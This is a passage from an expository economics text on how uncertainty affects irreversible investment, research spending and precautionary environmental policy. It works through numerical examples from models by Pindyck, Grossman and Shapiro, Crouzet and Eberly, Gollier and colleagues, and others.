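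Suppose the prize is 100, annual progress equals the square root of annual spending, and the firm knows it has to cover a distance of 20. The programme is worth 36, and the firm starts by spending 1.44 a year. Now suppose the distance is either 10 or 30, with equal probability. The programme is worth 39, and the firm starts by spending 1.56 a year. Its spending rises to 2.72 a year by the time it has covered 10. It then either wins the prize or finds that it has another 20 to go and cuts its spending to 1.44 a year.

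Grossman and Shapiro prove that a risky programme is always worth more than a safe one with the same expected distance, so with a positive interest rate the firm always starts the risky one faster. The firm in the example never gives up, but it gains from being able to slow down after bad news.

Without uncertainty, the firm in Grossman and Shapiro's model spends more as it gets closer to the prize, because discounting lowers the present value of later costs. But in an extension of Pindyck's model that lets the firm vary its pace, spending falls near the end, since there is little left to learn. A firm that spends mainly to get information should therefore spend much of the money early.

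In Grossman and Shapiro's model, some risk is always better than none, but more risk can be worse. In a numerical version of their example, which has no discounting, winning a prize of 200 is equally likely to take spending of 20 or more than the firm would ever spend. The firm spends 20 in either case, so the programme is worth 0.5 × 200 − 20 = 80.

Now suppose the near distance is more spread out. The firm has a one in four chance of getting the prize immediately without spending anything, a one in four chance of finding it after spending 40, and still a one in two chance that it is out of reach. The average distance hasn't changed, but the programme is now worth 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × (200/3 − 40) = 70.

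The firm has lost 10 because, when the prize is out of reach, it now finds out after spending 40 instead of 20. Information that arrives at the same time and cost can't make the firm worse off, but a wider spread of outcomes may change when the information arrives. Grossman and Shapiro show that extra risk helps if the firm was already planning to raise its spending throughout the part of the programme that the risk affects.

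### What the resolution effect needs

The early stages have to be informative. Pindyck assumes that a project is equally uncertain in all its phases, but expects the threshold to rise much further if the firm resolves most of the uncertainty early. In Roberts and Weitzman's example of a new aircraft, wind-tunnel tests on small models cost little compared with the whole project but reveal a lot about whether the aircraft will work, so the firm can apply a very lenient rule at first. If every dollar of spending removes the same amount of variance, a very large project has to meet something close to the ordinary NPV rule at the start. A firm that can choose the order of its stages should begin with those that reveal the most per dollar.

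A firm also has more reason to spend early if it can learn without committing much. In *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (2024), the firm learns faster the more it has invested, but it can't reverse any of the investment, so it has to weigh quicker learning against the danger of putting more money into a bad project. A pilot reduces that danger by letting a firm learn before it commits most of the money. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, a company can try a system at limited cost, then either pay much more to deploy it or drop it.

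The firm must actually be able to stop the project later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning by Adner and Levinthal (2004) that a series of decisions isn't automatically a real option. The firm needs a credible right to stop, a limit on what it can lose, and a later decision that matters. Starting the two-stage project was worth 0.4 only because the firm could cancel it without paying anything. If its contracts charged a cancellation penalty, the firm would pay it half the time, so a penalty of 0.8 would eliminate the gain.

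Finally, the firm has to be willing to stop. Suppose the managers of the two-stage project might insist on paying for the extra stage, at a loss of 1.2. If the chance of that is more than two in three, the firm shouldn't start the project, even though it could always stop.

Managers may find it hard to stop a project because an abandoned project looks like a mistake. Weitzman and colleagues point out that money spent on a failed first stage can look wasted, even though the possibility of failing early was the reason to begin. A firm that punishes managers for abandoning projects encourages them to continue bad ones or to avoid starting ones that would probably end early.

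Firms can also abandon projects that they should have finished. Pindyck cites a model by MacKie-Mason (1991) in which this happens when the managers who decide whether to continue have different interests from the investors who pay, and the two sides learn different things about the project's cost.

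## What decides which effect is stronger?

A project can have both external uncertainty, which gives the firm a reason to wait, and technical uncertainty, which gives it a reason to start. A small change to Pindyck's two-stage project shows how these effects combine.

The firm still pays 1 for the opening stage, and the extra stage still costs 2 on average. By doing the opening stage, the firm learns whether the rest of the job is easy, which lowers the cost of the extra stage by t, or hard, which raises it by t. Wages will also fall or rise next period, whatever the firm does, and this lowers or raises the same cost by e. All outcomes are equally likely, and the interest rate is zero.

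The firm loses nothing by waiting to see what happens to wages, so it should start today only if starting would still be worthwhile after wages had risen. The extra stage would then cost 2 + e + t if the job was hard and 2 + e − t if it was easy. If the firm would finish only an easy job, starting is worth

−1 + ½(V − 2 − e + t)

which is at least zero when the payoff V is at least 4 + e − t. External uncertainty raises the required payoff and technical uncertainty lowers it by the same amount. Now let σ stand for total uncertainty, and split it so that t = βσ and e = (1 − β)σ. The required payoff is 4 + (1 − 2β)σ. More uncertainty raises it if β is below one half and lowers it if β is above one half.

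That rule holds only when t is at least 1. If t is smaller, the firm would finish even a hard job, so what it learns in the opening stage doesn't change its decision, and the required payoff is 3 + e. If three quarters of the uncertainty is technical, the required payoff rises from 3 to 3.33 as σ rises from 0 to 1.33, then falls back to 3 as σ rises to 2. So the effect of more uncertainty depends on how much there already is, as well as on its source.

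Similarly, in Pindyck's analysis of nuclear plants, even the lower of his two levels of external uncertainty cut the cost limit sharply, while the lower level of technical uncertainty barely changed it.

### Crouzet and Eberly's model

Crouzet and Eberly put both kinds of uncertainty into a version of Pindyck's continuous model and vary the mixture. As before, V is the payoff and C is the expected remaining cost. If the firm spends x a year, then over a short time dt, C changes by

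dC = −x dt + σβ√(xC) dz + σ(1 − β)C dw

where dz and dw are independent random shocks that average zero. The terms are, in order, expected progress, technical uncertainty and external uncertainty, and only the last remains when x is zero. If β is 1, all of the uncertainty is technical, and if β is 0, all of it is external.

The firm spends as fast as it can when C is below the threshold C*, and nothing when C is above it. If some of the uncertainty is external, a firm above the threshold has only paused, because C may fall again. Write F(C) for the value of the project, as before. At the threshold,

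1 = −F′(C*) + ½σ²β²C* × F″(C*)

This is the condition in Crouzet and Eberly's *Supplemental appendix to "R&D Uncertainty and Cycles"* (2026). The paper itself leaves out the factor C* in the last term, apparently by mistake. As in Pindyck's model, a dollar spent at the threshold buys progress (−F′) and information (the last term) that are together worth exactly a dollar.

External uncertainty affects this condition only through F. If all of the uncertainty is external, the information term is zero, so the firm should spend a dollar only if reducing the remaining cost by a dollar raises the project's value by at least a dollar. The reduction is worth less than a dollar if the firm may never finish the project or if the cost may fall without any work. More external uncertainty raises the value of a project the firm hasn't begun but makes that value less sensitive to the project's current cost,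 so the firm requires a lower cost before it will spend.

When both kinds are present, a rise in σ makes the information from each dollar more valuable and the progress less valuable. The threshold rises if the information gains more value than the progress loses. Crouzet and Eberly calculate thresholds for V = 10, a maximum spending rate of 0.1 a year, an interest rate of 5%, and values of σ on either side of 0.40. They find that a small increase in σ lowers the threshold if β is below a critical value, so firms pause projects. If β is above that value, the threshold rises and firms start projects they otherwise would not have started.

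The critical β isn't a constant that one could look up for an industry. β multiplies the size of the shocks, so it isn't literally the share of uncertainty that is technical. The annual variance from external shocks, divided by the annual variance from technical shocks, is

((1 − β)/β)² × C/x

and C/x is the number of years of work left. In Crouzet and Eberly's example, a project with a remaining cost of 3 needs 30 years at the maximum rate. At a β of one half, external shocks therefore produce 30 times as much variance per year as technical ones, and the two are equal only when β is about 0.85. If the firm could do the same work in one year, they would be equal at one half.

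Thirty years is a long time for a research project, so the example is better evidence that a critical β exists than of where it lies. Without any uncertainty, the threshold in the example is

C* = (0.1/0.05) × ln(1 + 0.05 × 10/0.1) = 3.58

The firm won't spend even 4 to get 10, because it would have to wait about 40 years for the money.

The model also exaggerates the case for waiting, because external shocks alone can bring the remaining cost, C, close to zero. In reality, a fall in steel prices can make a power plant cheaper, but the firm still has to pay to build it. In the model, C changes by random percentages, so it shrinks towards zero on almost every path, although rare enormous increases keep its average constant. Crouzet and Eberly's appendix shows that with no interest and only external uncertainty, the firm never spends anything, because it waits for C to vanish.

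### Starting more projects and spending more money

Crouzet and Eberly measure the response to uncertainty by the threshold C*, because a firm with a higher C* is willing to start more projects. But the firm also abandons more of them, so its expected spending can fall, as it did in the two-stage project. The continuous model allows a fuller calculation.

Take the case with no interest and only technical uncertainty, where C* = (1 + σ²/2)V. Each dollar the firm spends lowers the expected remaining cost by a dollar on average, so the money already spent plus the remaining cost stays constant on average. The sum starts at C₀, the initial expected cost. When the firm stops, the remaining cost is zero if it has finished and C* if it has given up. If q is the probability of giving up, then

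expected outlay = C₀ − q × C*

To find q, note that the probability of eventually giving up can't be expected to change as the work goes on, or the firm's estimate would have been wrong. As a function of C, q therefore has to satisfy

½σ²C × q″(C) = q′(C)

It is 0 when C is 0, and 1 when C reaches C*. The solution is (C/C*)^(1 + 2/σ²), which gives

expected outlay = C₀ × [1 − (C₀/C*)^(2/σ²)]

for a project that starts below C*, and zero for one that starts above it. The table applies this to two projects that each pay 10. These figures are calculations from the model, and Crouzet and Eberly don't report them.

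| σ | Threshold C* | Expected cost 8: chance of finishing | Expected outlay | Expected cost 12: chance of finishing | Expected outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 8 | never starts | 0 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 95% | 7.5 | never starts | 0 |
| 0.75 | 12.8 | 88% | 6.5 | 26% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 15 | 85% | 5.7 | 49% | 4.3 |

The firm would start the cheaper project even without uncertainty. Uncertainty gives it more chances to stop, so it expects to spend less, and the project is worth 2.8 instead of 2 when σ is 1. Uncertainty makes the firm start the more expensive project, so its expected spending on that project rises from zero. The firm's total spending could rise or fall, depending on which kind of project it has more of.

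Suppose the firm has equal numbers of projects at every level of expected cost. Adding up the formula over all the projects below C*, total expected outlay is

1 + σ⁴/[4(1 + σ²)]

times what it would be under certainty. At a σ of 0.5, the firm starts 12.5% more projects but expects to spend only 1.25% more in total. At a σ of 1, it starts 50% more and expects to spend 12.5% more.

Timing also matters, because a survey in the first year would show a much larger effect than the projects' final accounts. If every project proceeds at the same pace, the firm initially spends 50% more at a σ of 1, because it has 50% more projects under way. Much of that increase disappears as the firm abandons the bad projects.

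### Deploying, piloting or waiting

A firm may also be able to choose how much to commit at the start. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* considers a company that can install an AI system across its business now, run a pilot, or wait a year. Its author, Gaurav Tewari, works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI companies. He discloses that he may hold investments the subject affects. The paper has no data on firms, but readers can check its algebra.

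Next year the company will learn M, which measures how good the best available AI has become. It can then earn kM from full deployment, where k is its own ability to use AI, and deployment has a sunk cost S. A pilot costs p and raises k by ℓ. Leaving out discounting, the value of waiting is

E[max(0, kM − S)]

and the value of piloting is

−p + E[max(0, (k + ℓ)M − S)]

In both cases, the company can decline to deploy if M is disappointing, so both payoffs are convex in M, and a mean-preserving spread never lowers the expected value of either. A company that deploys today has already paid S, and its payoff is proportional to improvements in M. The value of deploying therefore depends only on the average of M, and a spread leaves it unchanged.

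In one of Tewari's numerical cases, where M averages 1.8, piloting is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deploying −0.098. If M were certain to be 1.8, piloting would be worth 0.032, waiting would be worth nothing, and deploying would still be worth −0.098. Uncertainty raises the value of both alternatives to deployment, and in this case it raises the value of piloting more than that of waiting.

More uncertainty about M doesn't always favor running the pilot. Suppose S is 2, k is 1, and a pilot costing 1.8 would double k. If M is certain to be 2, waiting is worth nothing and the pilot is worth 2 × 2 − 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so the company should run it. If M is instead equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5, the value of the pilot rises to 0.5 × (2 × 3.5 − 2) − 1.8 = 0.7. But the value of waiting rises to 0.5 × (3.5 − 2) = 0.75, so the company should wait.

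The pilot helps most when M is high enough for a prepared company to deploy but too low for an unprepared one. A wider spread can make these middle values less likely. When M is very high, the company would deploy even without a pilot, and the pilot adds less for each further improvement in M.

Tewari's pilot also differs from a drug trial because it produces capability rather than information. The company knows in advance how much capability the pilot will add, and it will learn M next year whatever it does. All of the uncertainty is therefore external, but it can still lead the company to spend money now. Bloom (2013), in the literature review *Fluctuations in Uncertainty*, calls such opportunities growth options, where uncertainty encourages investment by increasing how much the firm could gain in the best outcomes. Tewari notes that a pilot would have a second source of value if it also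 revealed whether the system suited the company, but leaves this out of the model.

### Convex profits

Uncertainty can raise investment even when the firm neither buys information nor prepares for a later decision. Oi pointed out in 1961 that a firm able to adjust its output to the price earns more on average when the price varies than when it is stable at the same mean. Economist Writing Every Day's *Uncertainty Increases Profits?* (2026) explains the argument.

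Suppose it costs a firm q²/2 to produce q units. At a price of 10, the firm produces 10 units and makes a profit of 50. If the price is 5 half the time and 15 the other half, it produces 5 or 15 units and earns 12.5 or 112.5, which averages 62.5. The average is higher because the firm produces more when the price is high and less when it is low. If it had to choose its output before knowing the price, it would always produce 10 units and earn 50 on average, so it would gain nothing from the variation.

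Uncertainty justifies buying more machines only if it raises the expected profit from an additional machine, not just the firm's total profit. Hartman (1972) showed that it does for a competitive firm with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both labour and capital doubles output. In *Optimal Investment Under Uncertainty*, Abel (1983) studied a firm that pays increasing costs to change its capital quickly. Such a firm can hire more workers for each machine when the price is high. If wages are two thirds of its costs, the profit per machine is proportional to the cube of the price. If the price is equally likely to be 20% above or 20% below its average, expected profit per machine is 12% higher than if the price stayed at its average, because 1.2³ and 0.8³ average 1.12. Economists call this the Oi-Hartman-Abel effect.

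*On the Sign of the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Caballero, 1991) showed that uncertainty can still raise investment when the firm can't resell its machines. In its competitive case, a machine earns the same amount however many others the firm owns. Buying one today doesn't make buying another tomorrow less worthwhile, so the firm gives up no option by investing. McDonald and Siegel's firm, by contrast, has only one project, and building it today uses up the right to build it later.

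The result changes if each additional machine is worth less than the last, for example because the firm has to lower its price to sell more. A firm that buys too many machines today may then be stuck with them when demand falls. Caballero calculates the effect of uncertainty for a firm whose sales fall by 2.5% when it raises its price by 1%. If shrinking costs this firm as much as expanding, uncertainty has almost no effect on its investment. The more expensive shrinking is relative to expanding, the more uncertainty reduces investment.

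Caballero accepts Pindyck's objection to the perfectly competitive case. If all the firms in an industry expand when the price is high, they bring it back down, but they can't get rid of their machines when it is low. Competition then removes some of the good outcomes and leaves the bad ones, so it isn't safe to assume the average price stays the same. Leahy and Whited looked for the convexity effect among American manufacturers in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) and found no evidence of it.

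### Long construction times

A firm that waits for good news may be too late to profit from it. Bernanke's bad news principle assumes that the firm gets the full benefit of a good outcome whether or not it waits, which is not true if a factory takes a long time to build.

Suppose the firm pays 30 to begin a factory and 70 to finish it a year later. By then it will know whether the finished factory is worth 145 or 65, each equally likely. If it begins now, it will abandon the factory after bad news, so beginning is worth

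−30 + 0.5 × (145 − 70) = 7.5

If the firm waits for the news before beginning, it will open a year late and get only four fifths of the factory's value. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (0.8 × 145 − 100) = 8, so the firm should wait. If the two outcomes are instead 175 and 35, the average is still 105, but beginning is worth 22.5 and waiting is worth 20, so the firm should begin. It avoids the bad outcome under either plan, but waiting loses a fifth of the good outcome, and that fifth is now larger.

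Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) showed that construction lags can weaken or reverse the delay effect in a standard model of irreversible investment. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, found a similar reversal for an electric utility that can't abandon its plants but must pay for shortages. Demand grows by 350 megawatts a year on average, and the utility chooses when to start each plant and how large to make it. A megawatt of unmet demand costs two and a half times as much per year as a megawatt of idle capacity.

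In the model, the effect of raising the standard deviation of annual demand growth from 10 to 450 megawatts depends on how long plants take to build. If they take one year, the utility waits until its shortage reaches about 440 megawatts instead of 70, which delays the next plant by about a year on average. It also builds a larger plant, of about 1,270 megawatts instead of 920. If plants take eight years, the utility starts slightly earlier, and the size of the plant hardly changes.

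When construction is quick, the utility can deal with a shortage soon after it appears, so it worries mainly about building plants it won't need. Slow construction makes shortages a worry too, and the two concerns roughly cancel. At a zero interest rate, they cancel exactly for any construction time longer than about ten months, so uncertainty has no effect on the utility's plans.

Despite the delay, the utility's average spare capacity rises from 44 to 133 megawatts even with one-year construction, partly because it can't remove plants when demand falls. With eight-year construction, the average goes from a shortage of 20 megawatts to a surplus of 292.

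A long lag doesn't guarantee that uncertainty will encourage investment. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, solved a modified version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model and found that uncertainty discourages investment when the lag is short. When the lag is long enough, investment rises and then falls as uncertainty increases. Uncertainty encourages investment over a wider range if the lag is longer or profits are more convex. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that longer lags and greater uncertainty stop raising the investment threshold if the firm can recover enough of its spending or the project is growing fast enough.

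## Does expecting to learn more justify more precaution today?

So far, the irreversible act has been an investment, but it can also be a harm, such as flooding a valley or releasing a gas that stays in the air for a century. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that someone who expects to learn more about such a harm has a reason to avoid causing it now. Henry reached the same conclusion that year.

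Expecting to learn more before the next decision is easy to confuse with being more uncertain today. More uncertainty today means a wider spread in how bad the harm might be, while expecting to learn more means that better evidence will arrive before the next decision, with today's spread unchanged.

Suppose a government can build a permanent dam in a valley now or next period. Building now brings an extra 6 in the first period. In the second period, a dam is worth 50, while an untouched valley is worth either 20 or 70 with equal probability.

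Damming now yields 6 + 50 = 56. If the government will learn nothing, it should dam now, because damming next period yields only 50 and the untouched valley is worth only 45 on average. If it will learn the valley's value before the second period, it can dam the valley if it is worth 20 and keep it if it is worth 70. Waiting then yields 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 on average, so the government should leave the valley alone for now.

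The difference between 60 and 50 is the quasi-option value. If D is the second-period value of the dam and W that of the untouched valley, it equals

E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) derives this expression and shows that it is never negative and doesn't depend on risk aversion. He also shows that it is the same as a firm's option to postpone an investment, so Arrow and Fisher's argument is the delay effect applied to a dam.

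If full information will arrive later, more uncertainty today strengthens the case for waiting. If the valley will be worth either 0 or 90, for example, the quasi-option value is 20 instead of 10. But if no information is coming, the wider spread doesn't affect the decision, because the average value is still 45.

With the values still at 20 and 70, the quasi-option value depends on how accurate the information is. If a study will identify the right value 80% of the time, the quasi-option value is 5, which is less than the 6 the government would lose by waiting, so the government should build the dam now. If the study is right only 60% of the time, the quasi-option value is zero, because even a favourable result would raise the valley's expected value only to 50.

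### Epstein's condition

Unlike building a dam, many harmful acts can be done to a greater or lesser degree. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions about quasi-option value need to be modified in such cases. Today's act may also change how well off people are later, not just which choices they have. Epstein (1980) derived a general condition that covers these complications, and *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates that condition.

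J(a, p) is the highest welfare the decision-maker can expect in the second period, where a is the amount of the harmful act done today and p is the probability she will then assign to severe harm, after seeing the evidence. Better information spreads out the possible values of p, but their average must equal her present belief. Better information therefore produces a mean-preserving spread of beliefs, so Rothschild and Stiglitz's theorem applies.

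Let Jₐ be the slope of J with respect to a, which is the effect of a little more harm today on future welfare. If Jₐ is a concave function of p, better information lowers its average and the decision-maker should do less today. If Jₐ is convex, she should do more. (J itself is always convex in p, which is why free information never makes her worse off.)

Suppose the government can dam any fraction of the valley, with benefits in proportion, and p is the probability that the untouched valley is worth 70. Then

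Jₐ = 50 − max(50, 20 + 50p) = min(0, 30 − 50p)

This is zero until p reaches 0.6 and then falls, so it is concave and better information favours preservation.

In one of Epstein's examples, expecting to learn more can raise or lower investment today. A firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If additional workers make each machine more productive, the return on a machine rises more than in proportion to the price, so a firm that expects to learn the price before hiring should buy more machines. If workers and machines are close enough substitutes, it should buy fewer. Narain and colleagues define the irreversibility effect as a move towards whichever choice leaves the most flexibility. That need not be the smallest purchase, so they don't count the first case as a failure of the effect.

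### Precautions can be irreversible too

The government could leave the valley alone this period and dam it the next, so its precaution was easy to reverse. Some other precautions are not, because a policy's costs, as the OECD points out, can be as irreversible as its benefits, for example when the money is spent on equipment with only one use.

Suppose a town can build a sea wall for 30 this year or next. A wall built this year would prevent 5 of storm damage in the meantime. From next year on, rising water will do either 80 of damage or none without a wall, each equally likely. If the town will learn nothing by next year, it should build now, because building now yields 5 + 40 − 30 = 15 on average and building next year yields 40 − 30 = 10. If research will settle the question by next year, the town can wait and build only if the damage is coming, which yields 0.5 × (80 − 30) = 25 on average.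 It should then wait, so the prospect of learning reduces its protection today.

Bernanke's bad news principle applies here, though the bad news for the builder is that the sea was never dangerous. Building now would prevent 5 of damage but carry a one in two chance of wasting 30. If the later damage would be either 35 or 45, research couldn't change the decision, so the town should build immediately.

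Kolstad (1996) applied this reasoning to climate policy. A country that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is small can't quickly get rid of the equipment. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, explain that precautionary policies aren't optimal in Kolstad's model because it doesn't allow emissions controls to be loosened later. They also quote a 1995 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which said that cutting emissions rapidly may lead a country to scrap equipment it could have kept, while delay may force it to cut faster and scrap more equipment later.

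The prospect of learning doesn't always favour lower emissions, even if precautions are reversible and emissions aren't. Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that it can justify higher emissions today in what they called a textbook model of global warming. Being unable to remove a gas limits a country's later choices only if the country might want negative emissions, which Gollier and colleagues thought unlikely. Otherwise, the country can respond to bad news by cutting emissions, and having that option makes today's emissions less worrying.

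### Prudence and risk aversion

The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a version of the precautionary principle: where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Gollier and colleagues asked when this principle follows from ordinary expected-utility theory. They compare two societies that face the same risk and have the same beliefs today, but one of them expects better evidence later. In their conclusion, they describe that society as having more scientific uncertainty, because its beliefs will vary more.

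In their model, people consume c₁ of a possibly toxic product now and c₂ later. A fraction d of c₁ remains toxic, and each toxic unit does an unknown amount of damage, x, in the second period. Utility in that period is

v(c₂ − x(dc₁ + c₂))

People see the evidence about x before they choose c₂, which has two opposing effects on c₁. Because they can adapt c₂ to the evidence, they expect to be better off later, so they worry less about the future and consume more now. Gollier and colleagues call this the wealth effect. But people will also take larger risks after encouraging evidence, which makes their future harder to predict today. They consume less now to protect themselves against this, which is the precautionary effect.

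The size of the wealth effect depends on absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′. The size of the precautionary effect depends on absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly people want to save more when their future income becomes riskier. Let z = 1 − x be the net benefit of consuming one more unit later. For small risks, the expected marginal utility of second-period wealth is approximately

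v′ × [1 + (P/(2A) − 1) × (E[z])²/E[z²]]

where v′, P and A take their values for someone with no exposure to the risk. Better evidence raises the average of the last ratio, which is large when people have little doubt about whether the product does more good than harm. The −1 in the formula is the wealth effect, and P/(2A) is the precautionary effect. If P is greater than 2A, better evidence raises the value of wealth in the second period, so people should consume less of the product now. If P is less than 2A, they should consume more.

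With constant relative risk aversion γ and wealth w, A is γ/w and P is (γ + 1)/w, so P is greater than 2A only if γ is less than 1. Someone whose γ is 1 is indifferent to a gamble that is equally likely to double or halve her wealth. Expecting to learn more therefore justifies more precaution today only if people would accept this gamble. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining the high returns on shares would require a γ of about 30.

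The condition on P and A determines whether expecting to learn more justifies more precaution if the risk is small, if damage has only two possible levels, or if v belongs to a family of functions in which 1/A changes linearly with wealth (constant relative risk aversion is one example). With any other utility function, some improvements in evidence justify more precaution and others justify less.

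The table below gives the best value of c₁ in Gollier and colleagues' numerical example. People have 100 in each period apart from the product, 90% of c₁ stays toxic, and damage per unit is either 0.8 or 1.15, each equally likely. When people expect evidence, it will change the probability of the higher damage from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6. In the "wider damage" column, they expect no evidence and damage per unit is either 0.7 or 1.25, which leaves the average unchanged.

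| γ | No evidence expected | No evidence, wider damage | Evidence expected | Evidence expected, c₂ can't be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

In this example, more uncertainty today and more information tomorrow have opposite effects on c₁. When γ is 0.5, a wider range of damage raises consumption and the prospect of evidence lowers it. When γ is 2, both effects reverse. People who face a wider range of damage and expect no evidence plan to consume less of the product later, so they expect smaller gains and take smaller risks. People who expect evidence can plan to consume more after good news, so they expect larger gains and take larger risks. Consumption is still lowest in every column when γ is 2, because the condition concerns how evidence changes precaution, which is separate from how cautious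 people are to begin with.

In the last column, people can't take the product back out of the environment, so they may find later that they have already consumed too much. This gives them another reason to consume less now. When γ is 2, this effect offsets most but not all of the wealth effect. Gollier and colleagues prove that the precautionary conclusion still holds under irreversibility when P is at least 2A and one of the three conditions on the risk or the utility function holds. When P is less than 2A, irreversibility and the wealth effect have opposite effects on consumption today, and either may be larger.

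When γ is 1 and c₂ can be negative, expecting more evidence has no effect on how much precaution to take today. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may be why learning made little difference to the best policy in several climate models of the 1990s, which assumed a γ of 1. Others had used those results to argue for modest cuts in emissions.

Narain and colleagues object that the condition on P and A is sufficient for the irreversibility effect but not necessary. Both papers can be right, because the condition is needed to guarantee that every improvement in evidence calls for more precaution, but a particular improvement may do so without it. In Gollier and colleagues' simulations with a γ of 2, some small improvements in evidence lower consumption slightly once irreversibility matters. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also argues that the effect holds more widely than economists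 had thought, but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. With constant relative risk aversion, that means a high γ, which fits Gollier and colleagues' result.

### An unknown tipping point

In these models, the evidence comes from outside. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) studies a decision-maker whose only evidence is that a catastrophe hasn't happened yet. Her actions benefit her immediately but add to a stock, such as carbon in the atmosphere. Once the stock passes a tipping point, a catastrophe that ends all future benefits becomes possible, with a constant probability per year. She doesn't know where the tipping point is and can't tell when she has passed it. Once she has, nothing she does changes the risk.

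In their numerical case, the action with the highest immediate benefit is 2 a year, the discount rate is 1%, and the catastrophe arrives an average of one year after the stock passes the tipping point. If she knows that the tipping point is at a stock of 10, she starts at 0.59 a year and gradually slows to 0.20. She reaches 10 after about 25 years and then acts at the full rate of 2, since restraint can no longer prevent the catastrophe.

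Now suppose there is a 90% chance that the tipping point was at zero, so that she has already passed it, and a 10% chance that it is at 10. She starts at 1.85, because restraint is probably pointless. But each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the tipping point is still ahead. After five years, the probability that she has passed it falls from 90% to about 6%, and she has cut her action below what it would be if she had known from the start that the tipping point was at 10. Guillouet and Martimort call this the pseudo-learning effect.

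Moving from a known tipping point at 10 to the uncertain one adds uncertainty but also lowers the average from 10 to 1. For a mean-preserving spread, the known tipping point should be at 1, where Guillouet and Martimort's formula gives an initial action of 0.27. More uncertainty today, with the same average, therefore raises the initial action from 0.27 to 1.85. This result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing helps after the tipping point. If the decision-maker could still reduce the stock or the risk afterwards, she would have less reason to act freely just because she had probably passed the tipping point.

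Guillouet and Martimort also consider a decision-maker who notices immediately when she passes the tipping point. Suppose the tipping point could be anywhere up to 10, and the stock is just below 10. If she hasn't noticed passing it, she knows it is just ahead and acts at a rate of about 0.20. A decision-maker who wouldn't notice is almost sure that she has already passed it, so she acts at nearly the full rate of 2. Better information makes the decision-maker far more careful in this example, but Guillouet and Martimort establish this only for stocks close to the upper limit.

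### When the precautionary conclusion follows

Expecting to learn more favours the choice that is easier to reverse, so it supports precaution when the harm is permanent and the precaution is cheap to stop. A temporary ban on damming the valley cost 6, less than the quasi-option value of 10. If the ban also required a payment of 5 to cancel a construction contract, waiting would cost 11, more than the quasi-option value, and the government should build the dam.

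The information must also arrive without the harmful act. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assume this. Suppose the government could learn the valley's value only by damming a tenth of it. Damming a tenth would yield 0.1 × 56 + 0.9 × 60 = 59.6, compared with 56 for damming the whole valley now and 50 for waiting without information. The prospect of learning would therefore justify flooding a tenth of the valley now, while still protecting the rest.

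If today's act makes people poorer later, as in Gollier and colleagues' model, expecting to learn more reliably justifies more precaution only if people's prudence is at least twice their risk aversion. Gollier and Treich conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that the precautionary prescription has a "weak economic basis" because irreversibility isn't the only effect that matters.

Other arguments for precaution don't rely on future evidence. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, mention ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts*, consider lawmakers who can't write a rule for every situation and have to delegate to officials with biased beliefs. Capping these officials' early actions can improve welfare, even if a well-informed and unbiased official would sometimes want to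 exceed the cap.

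## What do firms do when uncertainty rises?

Uncertainty tends to rise in recessions. If it discourages firms from building factories but encourages them to do research, a recession should cut spending on factories more than spending on research. Crouzet and Eberly used data on the American private sector from 1950 to 2024 to measure how closely each kind of investment moves with value added, a measure of the sector's output. After removing long-run trends from both investment and value added, they found a correlation of 0.73 for equipment and structures and 0.45 for research and development (R&D), based on 289 quarterly observations. For non-financial corporations alone, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.26.

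Swings in output account statistically for about half of the variance in spending on equipment and structures, but only a fifth of the variance in R&D spending (these shares are the squares of the first pair of correlations). R&D also rose as a share of value added during the recessions of 1982, 1990, 2008 and 2020.

A positive correlation still means that R&D tends to fall when output does, so these data don't show firms responding to uncertainty by doing more research. Crouzet and Eberly claim only that the resolution effect could offset part of the fall in R&D that a recession would otherwise cause.

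The size of the gap depends on how one measures investment. When Crouzet and Eberly divide investment by the existing capital stock, the correlations drop to 0.38 and 0.09. Among listed companies, the annual figures are 0.37 and 0.26, and chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Crouzet and Eberly also conclude that most of the cyclical movement in R&D happens within firms, which matters because the resolution effect concerns what a single firm does. But the within-firm correlation for R&D is only 0.18, which isn't statistically different from zero.

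The larger problem is that none of these calculations includes a measure of uncertainty. A recession also lowers expected sales and makes borrowing harder, and either could affect spending on factories more than spending on laboratories. A firm with idle machines has little reason to buy more, but the prospects of a drug that will reach the market in ten years don't depend much on this year's sales.

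### Two other explanations for steady research spending

Barlevy (2007), as Crouzet and Eberly describe it, explains the mild response of R&D through opportunity costs that rise in booms, without appealing to uncertainty. A firm that puts engineers on research gives up more output when sales are high than it does in a recession.

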